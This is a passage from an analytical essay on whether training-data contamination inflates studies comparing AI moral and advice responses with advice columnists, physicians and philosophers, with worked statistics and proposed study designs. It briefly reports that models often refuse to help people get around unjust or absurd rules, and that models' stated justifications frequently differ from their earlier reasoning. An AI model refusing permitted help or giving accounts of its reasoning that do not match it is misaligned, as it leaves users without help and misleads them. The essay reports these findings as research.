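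More variety in the instructions doesn't remove this overlap. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) combines items from lists of moral tensions, relationships, settings and complications, and has Gemini 2.5 Flash write a dilemma for each combination. Three models then judge the options, and the researchers keep only the dilemmas on which the models disagree enough. This avoids easy cases, but it also makes the set unlike a columnist's mail, which includes many letters with a fairly clear answer.

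A generator's main advantage is that a tester can run it again for each new model and keep the new dilemmas private. Once generated dilemmas are published, later models may memorise them, as with any other published set. Off the Rails first appeared in 2023, and by 2025 researchers were using three of its dilemmas as examples of published cases that models might have memorised.

### Twelve published dilemmas and twelve new ones

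Kilov and colleagues published that later study, *Discerning What Matters*, in 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It is the best-known comparison of models and people on both published and new dilemmas. They tested six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3.

The first experiment used three dilemmas each from Off the Rails, DailyDilemmas, Moral Stories and a 2023 paper on ethical reasoning. One was the famous case of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Each model listed up to five morally relevant features of the case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, recommended an action and named any further information that would help. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions for three dilemmas each.

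The 590 raters then compared pairs of answers, choosing which was better at identifying the relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a clear conclusion and asking for missing information. The researchers turned these choices into a score, β, for each model, with the lay answers fixed at zero. The score converts to a probability by the same formula as a reward model's scores.

GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying relevant features, so raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five questions.

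For the second experiment, the researchers selected 30 real-life narratives from an unpublished collection of 351. They had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. An independent moral philosopher then chose the best 12. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. Three thin children in worn clothes try to hug him, boxes cover the floors, a train passes and dogs bark. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. Readers have to infer from these details that the children might need help.

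This time there were 586 raters, and professional philosophers also wrote answers. These are the scores for identifying relevant features, where "no clear difference" means that the result did not differ significantly from the lay answers:

| | Published dilemmas | New dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | no clear difference |
| o1 | 0.24 | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
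| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Philosophers | not included | no clear difference |

Raters would prefer Claude's answer to a lay person's about 53% of the time on the published dilemmas and 41% on the new ones. Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighting the features. No model differed clearly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and philosophers did no better than lay people on any question.

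### Why contamination may not explain the drop

Kilov and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to the loss of overlap with training data and partly to the loss of cues about what matters. Their experiments can't separate the two, because the new dilemmas were unpublished but also contained more irrelevant detail and less moral language. A model that had never trained on any of the 24 dilemmas might still do worse on the new ones because relevant details, such as three thin children, are harder to pick out among boxes and barking dogs.

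Contamination could also help a model less in this study than in an exam, because the published sources contain the dilemmas but generally not a ranked list of features with reasons. Heinz is an exception because psychologists have discussed the case for decades. In the translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, adding only the source sentences to the training data, without their translations, had small, inconsistent effects. If the same holds for advice, a model would have gained little from training on most of the published dilemmas alone.

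Another complication is that GPT-4o edited the new dilemmas and was then tested on them. Its own wording may have been easier for it to interpret, or it may have added details that it could later identify as irrelevant. It was not among the three models that did worse than lay people, which is consistent with an advantage from editing, but neither were o1 and Llama, so the results don't show whether the editing mattered.

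The human answers were also better than a typical person's. For each dilemma, the researchers chose the best of several lay answers, favouring extensive and persuasive reasons, but used each model's first answer. This favours people in both experiments, so it doesn't by itself explain the drop. But it means Claude did worse than selected human answers, which is a weaker finding than doing worse than people in general. Selection helped the philosophers less, because each dilemma had only three philosophers' answers to choose from, compared with four to six lay answers if recruitment matched the first experiment. This may be one reason the philosophers did not do better than lay people.

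The two groups of raters also differed. In the first experiment, 69% lived in the United States or Canada, while in the second, 73% lived in the United Kingdom. On average, 73% of the second group agreed on which answer in a pair was better. If eight raters chose by tossing coins, the larger side would contain about 64% of them on average. Kilov and colleagues found that the agreement was greater than chance, but the raters still often disagreed. They may also have responded to differences in style between people's writing and a model's.

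More raters would make the scores for these 12 dilemmas more precise, but wouldn't show how a model would do on other dilemmas. On this set, Claude's result is very unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek's is less certain, because with 30 comparisons between models and lay people, one or two would probably pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

### Separating novelty from clutter

A better design would cross the two changes, giving four groups of dilemmas. Kilov and colleagues' results fill only two of them, shown here with Claude's estimated win rate against the lay answers:

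| | Plain | Cluttered |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 53% | not tested |
| New | not tested | 41% |

If contamination caused the whole drop, Claude should score about 53% on published dilemmas with added clutter and 41% on new, plain ones. If clutter caused the whole drop, the two scores should be reversed. If contamination and clutter had equal effects, Claude should score about 47% on both groups.

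Contamination might also help only when the model recognises the original text. Claude would then score 53% on the published, plain dilemmas and 41% on the other three groups, because clutter would disguise the published ones. To detect this, a researcher would calculate how much the benefit of publication shrinks when clutter is added:

(published plain − new plain) − (published cluttered − new cluttered)

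In this example, the result is (53 − 41) − (41 − 41), or 12 percentage points. It would be zero if the effects of contamination and clutter simply added together.

One person, or one model that isn't being tested, should edit the dilemmas in all four groups. New human participants should answer dilemmas from every group, and the rules for selecting their answers should be the same across groups. The researcher should draw the raters from one pool and assign them at random.

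Twelve dilemmas per group would probably be too few. If a model's win rate varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 20 points, the study needs about 22 dilemmas per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect of publication, averaged over plain and cluttered versions. It needs about 87 per group for the same chance of detecting a 12-point difference in that effect between plain and cluttered versions.

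Other studies provide evidence about clutter alone. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) adds irrelevant material to three existing benchmarks. According to Zhu and Lazar's summary, this material can shift models' judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. But in Kilov and colleagues' later study with newly generated cases, newer models listed largely the same features when clutter was added. The studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Neither compared published and new dilemmas under the same conditions, so they can't show how much of the 2025 drop came from contamination.

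### Matching old and new dilemmas for difficulty

Comparing published and new dilemmas is fair only if they are equally difficult. Suppose 60% of the published dilemmas are clear cases and 40% are contested, while only 30% of the new ones are clear. A model that agrees with the crowd on 90% of clear cases and 60% of contested ones will score 78% on the published set and 69% on the new one, a nine-point gap that has nothing to do with memory. If the researcher compares equal numbers of clear and contested cases from each set, the model scores 75% on both.

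Forum votes are one measure of difficulty. Russo and colleagues give each post a consensus level, from 0.5 when commenters split evenly to 1.0 when they all agree. A researcher could group posts into bands by consensus level and compare old posts with new ones within each band. The bands should be wide because the measure is noisy. Posts in the Russo study average about 30 direct replies. If 70% of the forum would side with the writer, the share among 30 independent commenters would often fall anywhere from 62% to 78%.

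Letters and generated dilemmas have no votes, so the researcher has to collect human judgments. Before their main experiment, Fränken and colleagues had 80 people rate how bad the harms and how good the benefits were in ten stories, to check that mild harms came with mild benefits and severe harms with large ones. They used only the mild versions, because a severe harm can hide the effect of everything else. A study of old and new letters could ask people similar questions about both sets, and also ask how hard each case was and how confident they were in their advice.

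The researcher should also match the new dilemmas to the published ones in subject, length and the form of the question. Some of Kilov and colleagues' published dilemmas state the conflict and ask the reader to choose between two actions. Several of the new ones end by asking what the person should do, which leaves the reader to work out the options.

Matching can still fail if the two sets differ in a way nobody measured. Checking with an older model that trained on neither set is as useful here as in membership inference, provided the model is good enough to give meaningful answers.

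### Newer models and a second look at the marking schemes

Kilov and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. In two 2026 publications, their co-author Seth Lazar is more optimistic about current models.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar argue that MoReBench's comparison was unfair because the experts wrote marking schemes while the models wrote open-ended analyses. They had models write marking schemes for 100 of the public cases and used the same automatic judge to check how much of the human schemes' content the models' schemes covered. Three leading models covered 84% to 89%, whereas their open-ended answers had scored 68% to 72%.

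The change of task may explain part of this rise. A marking scheme is a long list, so it has more chances to include each point than an essay that defends one course of action. The judge also answered a different question, which was whether the model's list expressed the same moral point as the human criterion. Four small models covered 81% to 86%, although their open-ended answers scored only 53% to 58%. This could mean that small models can identify most of what matters in a dilemma, as Zhu and Lazar conclude, or that a long list covers most of the points without much judgment.

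The public schemes appeared in 2025, so a model from 2026 may have trained on them. But Mistral 7B, one of the small models, came out in September 2023 and still covered 86% of the human content. It can't have memorised the schemes, so a model can do well on this task without contamination.

Zhu and Lazar then examined the human criteria. MoReBench's instructions require criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever line of argument they take. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to flag criteria as too specific and propose more general versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the proposals. This process changed 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria (44%). The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 17 and 21 points.

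This shows that the original scores depended heavily on how the experts had worded their criteria, but not that the models match experts. More general criteria are easier for anyone to meet, and Zhu and Lazar did not mark human analyses against the revised criteria. The two models that revised the criteria were also among those scored, although their gains were close to the average. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without human analyses for comparison, they can't say whether an original score of 60% is above or below human level.

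MoReBench includes a small human comparison. To check the marking, experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 cases. The good analyses averaged 0.53, and good analyses that defended the opposite conclusion averaged 0.55. The scale is unclear because the printed formula appears to run from −1 to 1, while the text describes a scale from 0 to 100. If the scores run from −1 to 1, the experts met about 77% of the criteria by weight, slightly more than most models in the re-examination. If 0.53 means 53 out of 100, the experts met just over half, and the models did better.

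In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), Lazar concludes that reasoning competently about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". He cites the re-examined marking schemes and the later study in which clutter hardly changed the features models listed. He also calls the 2025 dataset "just too small" and doubts that raters' preferences deserve much weight, since length and style can sway them.

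Lazar describes the 2025 study as adding noise to its cases and finding that the models then did worse relative to people. This description omits that the second experiment also switched from published dilemmas to new ones. If the noise caused the drop, the later results suggest that newer models have largely overcome the problem. If contamination caused it, the later results provide little evidence about whether the problem remains, because all the cases in the later study were new.

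Lazar himself warns that the later test may be too easy to show differences between good models. Looking beyond single cases, he also reports that models often refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, and that even the best models scored only 70% to 80% on a test of whether their preferences were consistent with one another. A columnist's readers would notice such inconsistency only by comparing the advice in many letters.

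## What the best-known comparisons with human experts controlled for

The best-known comparisons of AI advice with advice from human experts appeared between 2023 and 2026 and tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. In most of them, the experts' replies were already public. Some researchers chose questions too recent for the model to have trained on, some mixed old and new questions, and some used cases from public websites without discussing contamination.

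### Letters from both sides of the cutoff

*ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) covered the widest range of columns. The researchers drew five questions at random from each of ten columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners, Ask a Manager and The Ethicist. On June 14, 2023, they put each of the 50 questions to GPT-4 in a fresh session, asked only for a response, and kept the first answer.

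About 400 people recruited online each read one question with both replies, without knowing who had written them. They judged which reply was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall. GPT-4 won on all five counts. But its replies averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142, so the researchers repeated the survey with about 400 more people and new GPT-4 replies averaging 143 words. GPT-4 again won on all five counts. Participants couldn't tell which reply came from GPT-4, with 54% guessing correctly in the first survey and 49% in the second.

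The paper shows the win rates only in a chart, but the test statistics are enough to estimate them for the second survey. If p is the share of the 400 participants who preferred GPT-4, then

t = (p − 0.5) / √(p × (1 − p) / 399)

For "better overall", t was 10.2, which gives a win rate of about 73%. The same calculation gives about 69% for empathy and 77% for completeness.

The 50 questions appeared between November 2019 and June 2023. Howe and colleagues do not report which exact version of GPT-4 they used or any check for contamination. The version in the Wharton experiment had training data up to September 2021. If the version Howe and colleagues used had the same cutoff, and the questions were spread evenly over the period, about 26 of them appeared before it. Any of those questions, along with the columnist's reply, could have been in GPT-4's training data.

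Howe and colleagues have posted their data online, so anyone who looks up when each letter appeared could compare the earlier letters with the later ones. The later letters in the second survey would provide about 190 judgments, enough to estimate GPT-4's win rate on unseen letters to within about six percentage points.

GPT-4 probably won on those letters too. If it had only tied on them, its win rate p on the earlier letters would have to satisfy

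(26 × p + 24 × 50%) / 50 = 73%

which gives p = 94%. Contamination is unlikely to have produced such a lopsided result, because a model that copies the columnist only ties.

A reanalysis would reveal less about how much contamination changed the score. With about eight raters per letter, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups of letters is roughly ±9 points. Adding the judgments from the first survey would reduce it to about ±6. The groups also differ in subject matter, since the earlier letters cover the first 18 months of the pandemic. Even a difference of zero wouldn't rule out contamination, because its effects on a win rate can cancel out.

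*ChatGPT Giving Relationship Advice* (Hou, Leach and Huang, 2024) split its data by date in this way, though it compared the model with a crowd instead of experts. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 posts from Reddit's relationships forum, each with several commenters' suggestions, asked it to rank the suggestions by reliability, and compared its rankings with the forum's votes. The dataset had 12,129 posts from before the September 2021 cutoff and 1,009 from after it.

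They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. With eight suggestions per post, the average was 0.069 before the cutoff and 0.071 after it. With only the most and least popular suggestions, the average was −0.189 before and −0.166 after, so the model preferred the more popular one 41% and 42% of the time.

Hou and colleagues conclude that possible exposure in training made a negligible difference. But the model's rankings hardly matched the voters' on either group of posts, and they varied a lot between runs. The model ranked the suggestions for 3,920 posts with eight suggestions each four times, and it never gave the same ranking all four times for any post. So much random variation would make an effect of memorised votes hard to detect. The training data may also have included the comments without their scores, in which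 case the model had no crowd ranking to memorise.

Another comparison, by Danica Dillion and colleagues, uses only letters to Appiah. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the letters predate GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model may have been trained on them. Memorising Appiah's replies doesn't by itself explain why GPT-4o was rated above him, but having also memorised criticism of those replies might partly explain it.

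The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different objection, telling Scientific American that people who read an answer quickly might have legitimate trouble accepting one that Appiah had thought about at length. Howe and colleagues also recruited their participants online, so the objection applies to their study too. It would still apply if all the letters were new.

### Questions too recent for the model

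Meincke and colleagues' own letters don't have this problem. Their paper reports the 2023 Wharton experiment as a pilot, and then a larger, preregistered study that used the same 20 letters. OpenAI had stopped changing that version of GPT-4 before the letters appeared, so this is the strongest date control in any of these studies.

The pilot had three groups of raters: 100 people recruited online, 69 Wharton MBA students, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). One expert never responded. Appiah and GPT-4 had almost identical average scores out of 7 for single replies, and GPT-4 won slightly more than half of the paired comparisons.

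| | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 5.05 | 5.06 | 59.6% |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51.3% |

GPT-4's overall win rate was 57%. Of the three groups, only the lay people showed a statistically significant preference. The paper concludes that experts find the model's advice as valuable as Appiah's, but only 11 experts made paired choices, for a total of 110. The confidence interval for GPT-4's win rate among these experts runs from about 34% to 75%, so they might have had a clear preference in either direction.

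Terwiesch and Meincke also recruited most of the academic raters outside the United States to reduce the chance that these raters had already seen the column. About a tenth of the lay raters read the column regularly and might have recognised Appiah's reply.

The letters were new, but GPT-4 could imitate Appiah's style from the reply in its prompt and probably from earlier columns in its training data. Terwiesch told Scientific American that GPT-4 "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". The pilot shows that GPT-4 could match a columnist it had learned to imitate. It might have done worse against a columnist whose work was in neither its prompt nor its training data.

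Appiah had another explanation, according to Terwiesch in a Penn Today article. Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. The AI could have learned such an average from millions of texts about honesty, money and family, even if none of the 20 letters were among them.

New letters can also put a model at a disadvantage. In one of the 20 letters, the head of a college department asks about the ethics of using ChatGPT for administrative work. GPT-4's training data ended more than a year before ChatGPT existed, while Appiah could draw on months of public debate about it.

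In the larger study, 642 lay people judged the same letters under one of three conditions. Those who saw both replies without their sources chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who knew the sources. The third group saw no replies and said whom they would rather ask, picking the AI in 27.4% of cases. Readers' attitudes to AI can therefore change a result by several points even when the replies are the same.

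Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues also tried to use recent letters in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025). They built a chatbot on GPT-4 and compared it with the psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists who answer readers in the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. They collected 26 columns, gave the chatbot 20 of them to consult, and tested it on the other six. The model's training data ended in early 2023, and five of the six test columns appeared too late to be in it. A reader could drop the sixth and recalculate, but only five letters would remain.

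The chatbot had many examples of one author's style to draw on. That author had written about half of the 26 columns, including four of the six in the test, so roughly ten of the 20 columns the chatbot could consult were by the same person. The article doesn't say whether the chatbot could search the web, where it might have found the published replies.

Forty-three licensed clinicians rated the replies, fewer than the 64 planned. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the chatbot higher for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05) and motivational empathy (3.66 against 3.27). Its leads in scientific quality and cognitive empathy were not statistically significant. The clinicians couldn't tell which replies came from the chatbot, but their guesses were closely linked to their ratings. Replies they thought an expert had written averaged 4.12 for emotional empathy, compared with 2.42 for those they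 attributed to AI. The clinicians may have marked down replies that seemed artificial, or assumed that AI had written the ones they disliked.

A widely cited medical study also used recent questions. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, drew 195 questions at random from those that verified physicians had answered on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs in October 2022. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions that December. Three raters from a group of five health professionals, all co-authors, judged each pair of replies. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

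Hou and colleagues give ChatGPT's official training cutoff as September 2021, about a year before these questions appeared. The control is weaker if judged by release date, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a month after the questions appeared. The company could in theory have used some of them in late fine-tuning, but this is unlikely for a random sample of forum posts only weeks old.

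The physicians wrote 52 words on average and the chatbot 211. Howe and colleagues argue that comparing their empathy was inappropriate because the physicians focused on brevity and medical information and often weren't trying to be empathetic. They chose advice columns for their own study partly for this reason. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports similar results from a large online sample. It also found that the chatbot's replies contained more validation, more praise for seeking help and less directive language than the physicians'. A model can learn to write this way without having been trained on the question.

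*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* describes a similar test of newer models. The researchers collected the 50 latest questions from r/AskDocs on June 3, 2025 and gave them to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on August 18. The questions had been public for 11 weeks by then, and both models ran in apps that can search the web, so a training cutoff alone could not guarantee that the models had no access to physicians' replies. The researchers included those replies only as examples of what people could find online, not as a benchmark of what physicians can do.

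### Published cases with new or public answers

A test can also use old cases if the human answers are new. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used ten short scenarios from earlier psychological research. Five described moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five described breaches of social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 and 68 philosophy undergraduates explained why each act was or wasn't wrong.

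GPT-4 may have been trained on the scenarios, but no student answers had been published for it to memorise. It would also hardly have needed to memorise a verdict to judge that an armed robbery was wrong. The researchers selected the best student answers but used GPT-4's first answers, which favoured the students, much as Kilov and colleagues' selection favoured lay people.

A sample of 286 American adults compared the answers without knowing that some came from a computer. They rated GPT-4 higher on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and intelligence, but found no clear difference in compassion. On average, they agreed with GPT-4 on about two more of the ten scenarios than with the student. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified it more than half the time. Many cited word choice and length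 as clues. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the study, attributes the higher ratings to style. The original experiment can't confirm or rule this out, because GPT-4's answers differed from the students' in both style and content. It also provides no evidence about experts, since the human answers came from students in an introductory course.

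In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 51 cases from a public website on research ethics, where each case is followed by an expert's opinion. In one, a graduate student finds the last step in making a compound and hears a senior colleague take credit for it the next morning. They scored models by how similar their answers were to the experts' published ones, and memorisation can help more with this scoring method than with any other.

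The researchers combined four measures of similarity into a score from 0 to 1. Embedding similarity, which compares meaning, accounted for 54% of the score, and measures of shared or similarly spelled wording made up the rest. GPT-4o mini scored highest at 0.45, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.41. The paper gives no dates for the cases and describes no contamination check. All four models came out in 2024, so they could have trained on any case that was online before their training cutoffs.

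The scoring procedure would partly hide word-for-word copying. Language models condensed each expert opinion into five short sections before the comparison, so a model that reproduced the original would not match the summary exactly. A model that had memorised only the expert's main points could still score higher because of it. Because language models wrote the summaries, the wording probably also favoured the tested models over the four non-experts who answered the same cases. The non-experts scored well below the models on measures of shared wording.

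Scores of 0.41 to 0.45 don't show that memorisation played little part, because nobody measured how similar a second expert's opinion would have been to the first. A model's 0.45 might be suspiciously high if independent experts typically scored 0.35, but it would be unremarkable if they scored 0.60.

### The controls side by side

The cutoffs in this table are the developers' stated dates, as the studies or other researchers report them.

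| Study | Items | Model and cutoff | Control for contamination | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | 50 questions from ten columns, November 2019 to June 2023 | GPT-4, probably September 2021 | No check reported; dates span the likely cutoff | 404 and 401 people online | GPT-4 preferred, by about 73% at equal length |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | 20 Ethicist letters, May to August 2023 | GPT-4, September 2021 | All letters appeared after the model's release | 100 lay people, 69 MBA students, 17 experts | Equal ratings; 57% win rate |
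| Dillion and colleagues | Ethicist letters | GPT-4o | Cutoff partly overlaps with the letters | 900 people online | GPT-4o rated higher |
| Aharoni and colleagues | Ten scenarios from earlier research | GPT-4, cutoff not stated | Scenarios old, human answers new | 286 US adults | GPT-4 higher on seven of ten qualities |
| Franke Föyen and colleagues | Six newspaper columns | GPT-4, early 2023 | Five of six appeared after the cutoff | 43 clinicians | Chatbot higher on two of four measures |
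| Ayers and colleagues | 195 forum questions, October 2022 | GPT-3.5, September 2021 | All questions appeared after the cutoff | Five health professionals | 78.6% win rate |
| Du and colleagues | 51 research ethics cases, undated | Four models from 2024 | None described | None; scored by text similarity | 0.41 to 0.45 out of 1 |

### Why the gap between two studies is not the effect of contamination

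The Wharton pilot shows that GPT-4 could write advice that readers found about as useful as Appiah's without having trained on the letters. This makes it more plausible that GPT-4 also did well on the later letters in Howe and colleagues' study, which tested it in the same year. The pilot is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, which clearly beat Appiah on a set of letters, some of which it had seen, because GPT-4 is a different model and only nearly tied with him.

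The pilot can't show how much contamination helped in the other studies, because comparing win rates across studies gives contradictory results. GPT-4's 73% win rate in Howe and colleagues' second survey is 16 points higher than the pilot's 57%, which would suggest that having seen some of the letters helped. But it is about six points lower than the 78.6% GPT-3.5 achieved on questions from after its cutoff, and that comparison would suggest contamination hurt GPT-4's performance.

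The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of contamination. Howe and colleagues let GPT-4 write in its usual style and asked which reply was better, while the Wharton researchers had it imitate Appiah and asked which reply was more useful. Only five of Howe and colleagues' 50 questions came from "The Ethicist", and the columnists' replies averaged 142 words, compared with 343 for Appiah's in the pilot. Across all three studies, the AI's win rate falls as the human replies get longer, from 78.6% against the physicians' 52 words to 73% against 142 and 57% against 343. Three studies can't establish that length is the cause, but length fits their results better than contamination does.

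The difficulty of the questions can even reverse a result. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the questions came from health professionals, mostly physicians, and concerned complex drug treatments. Physicians clearly beat ChatGPT on the quality of information, and ChatGPT's replies were three to eight times as likely as theirs to contain factual errors.

Letters from a single column also vary a great deal in how often GPT-4's advice is chosen. In Meincke and colleagues' larger study, the log-odds of choosing GPT-4 had a standard deviation of about 0.62 between letters. If GPT-4's win rate on a typical letter were 53.7%, it would be about 68% on a letter one standard deviation more favourable to it and about 39% on a letter one standard deviation less favourable. With that much variation, win rates on two random sets of 20 letters could easily differ by up to ten percentage points, even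 if the model had seen none of the letters.

A new group of raters can also change the result. Lay people in the Wharton pilot chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those in the larger study who didn't know the sources. Some of this drop may be chance. The researchers also left out their planned attention checks because of a programming error, and careless answers would pull the win rate towards 50%. Both groups judged the same 20 letters, none of which GPT-4 had seen, so contamination can't explain any of the difference.

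## What a fair comparison with human experts requires

In Howe and colleagues' second survey, GPT-4 won about 73% of comparisons with advice columnists. People could cite that figure to support three claims: that readers prefer these GPT-4 replies to these columnists' replies, that GPT-4 would do as well on new letters, and that GPT-4 reaches its advice by weighing the considerations that matter. Contamination hardly affects the claim about preference, but it can undermine the other two.

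### Preference, transfer and reasoning

If readers preferred the model's reply, that is still true even if the model took its best point from a reader's comment on the column. An editor who only has to choose which of two texts to print could ignore contamination, except when deciding who deserves the credit.

The transfer claim depends on which letters the model has seen, because only its win rate on unseen letters helps predict how well it will answer the next one. That prediction is most reliable for letters to the same column. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded test items can also raise scores on other items from the same benchmark. A model that has read many old Ethicist letters may therefore do better on a new one than on a quarrel that someone describes to a chatbot.

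Contamination most weakens the claim that a model reasons about moral problems. If Appiah's reply to a letter is in the training data, the model may have memorized his reasons along with his conclusion, so a well-argued answer is poor evidence that it reasoned for itself. Testing the model only on letters it has not seen rules out this explanation, but it could still be repeating stock arguments from other columns.

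Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tried to test models' reasons by questioning the models about them. They gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas from the MoralChoice dataset and separated the reasoning before each verdict from the justification a user would see. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences. It then adapted the standard critical questions for that type of argument to the dilemma. The tested model answered them, and two judge models scored whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion.

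Seven of the nine models failed at least one criterion in fewer than 13% of cases. The researchers conclude that this counts against the strongest version of the facsimile hypothesis, in which an imitation of moral reasoning collapses when someone challenges its steps. But MoralChoice has been public since 2023, and the critical questions come from a theory of argument published in 2008. A model could have learned to answer such questions from written debates, much as it learned to give advice.

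The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, failed in about half of cases. They rarely contradicted themselves, but they often qualified their claims when challenged. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't separate justified qualifications from unjustified ones. A good adviser might also soften a claim when a reader raises a fair objection.

The cross-examination also gives a reason to distrust the explanations in a finished reply. Depending on the model, the reply's justification used a different type of argument from the model's earlier reasoning on 20.5% to 42% of the dilemmas. Some of these differences may come from inconsistent labelling by the judge. The researchers couldn't make the comparison for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI encrypts the model's reasoning.

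### Experts have read old cases too

A defender of the models could object that human experts also learn by reading. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Rini quotes in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, described a moral expert as someone "familiar with moral concepts and with moral arguments" who has time to gather information and think. Appiah has spent decades reading philosophy, and nobody discounts his advice for that reason. On this view, excluding letters that resemble a model's training data is like barring a doctor from treating any disease she has treated before.

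This is a good argument for counting most of what a model was trained on as expertise, including other advice columns, novels, philosophy and Appiah's earlier work. It doesn't justify counting the answer to the test case, because the transfer claim is about new cases. A doctor can use the experience of treating a hundred patients with similar symptoms on the next one, but reading a patient's final diagnosis in the file lets the doctor give the right answer without any skill and is no preparation for the next patient.

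A stranger's letter about the same kind of problem is harder to classify. But someone who has read it still has to decide whether the two situations differ in a way that matters, and that decision is a large part of giving advice.

A fair rule would let both the AI and the human experts use anything they have learned except the answer to the case being judged. A columnist normally meets this rule by writing the first reply. Forum commenters may not, because they can read earlier comments before writing their own.

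The model and the expert also need the same facts. When GPT-4 received the letter about using ChatGPT at work, it had no training data about ChatGPT, so a fair test would have included a short briefing or left the letter out. Researchers could also let both look things up, as an adviser normally would, as long as they block access to the column and any retellings of it.

This rule doesn't limit how much either side has read, although a model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. That difference would matter if we were asking whether models learn ethics more efficiently than people do, but not to someone who only wants to know whose advice will be better.

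### Philosophers and familiar cases

The doctor analogy holds only if experts gain a general skill from old cases. Research on philosophers gives some reason to doubt that they do, at least for famous thought experiments.

Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed undergraduate philosophy students in Warsaw for three and a half years, repeatedly asking them about the same well-known cases. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023), the students' judgments of two cases in moral philosophy changed during and after the year of their compulsory ethics course, but they did not change their judgments of a third, about whether to plug into a machine that simulates a happy life. The researchers found no persuasive evidence that training changed judgments about cases the students had not discussed in class. They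 suggest the students mostly adopted the standard interpretations they had to learn.

This resembles contamination, because the students had learned particular answers without becoming better at judging new cases. But the students were undergraduates, and the comparison group of cognitive science students had also taken some philosophy. In the comments on the article, Maćkiewicz agreed that generalisation to professionals should be limited.

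Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers on types of dilemmas that most of them knew, including versions of the trolley problem. In these, someone can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, or by pushing one person into its path. The order of the dilemmas influenced philosophers' judgments about as much as it influenced other people's.

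Rini objected that lay people and philosophers were doing different tasks. Most lay people had to judge the dilemmas for the first time, while philosophers could repeat answers they had given many times. Philosophers who did this should have shown no order effect, whether or not they were good at judging new cases. Those who did show one may have been inattentive or may never have settled on a view. Rini therefore recommended asking participants how confident they were and whether their opinions were stable.

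In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed up on this with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other fields. Among the philosophers, 77% said they already knew about trolley problems and the principle that philosophers usually discuss with them, and 40% said they already had stable opinions. Each participant rated a pair of dilemmas from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Across both groups, 24% rated pushing and diverting equally when diverting came first, compared with 45% when pushing came first.

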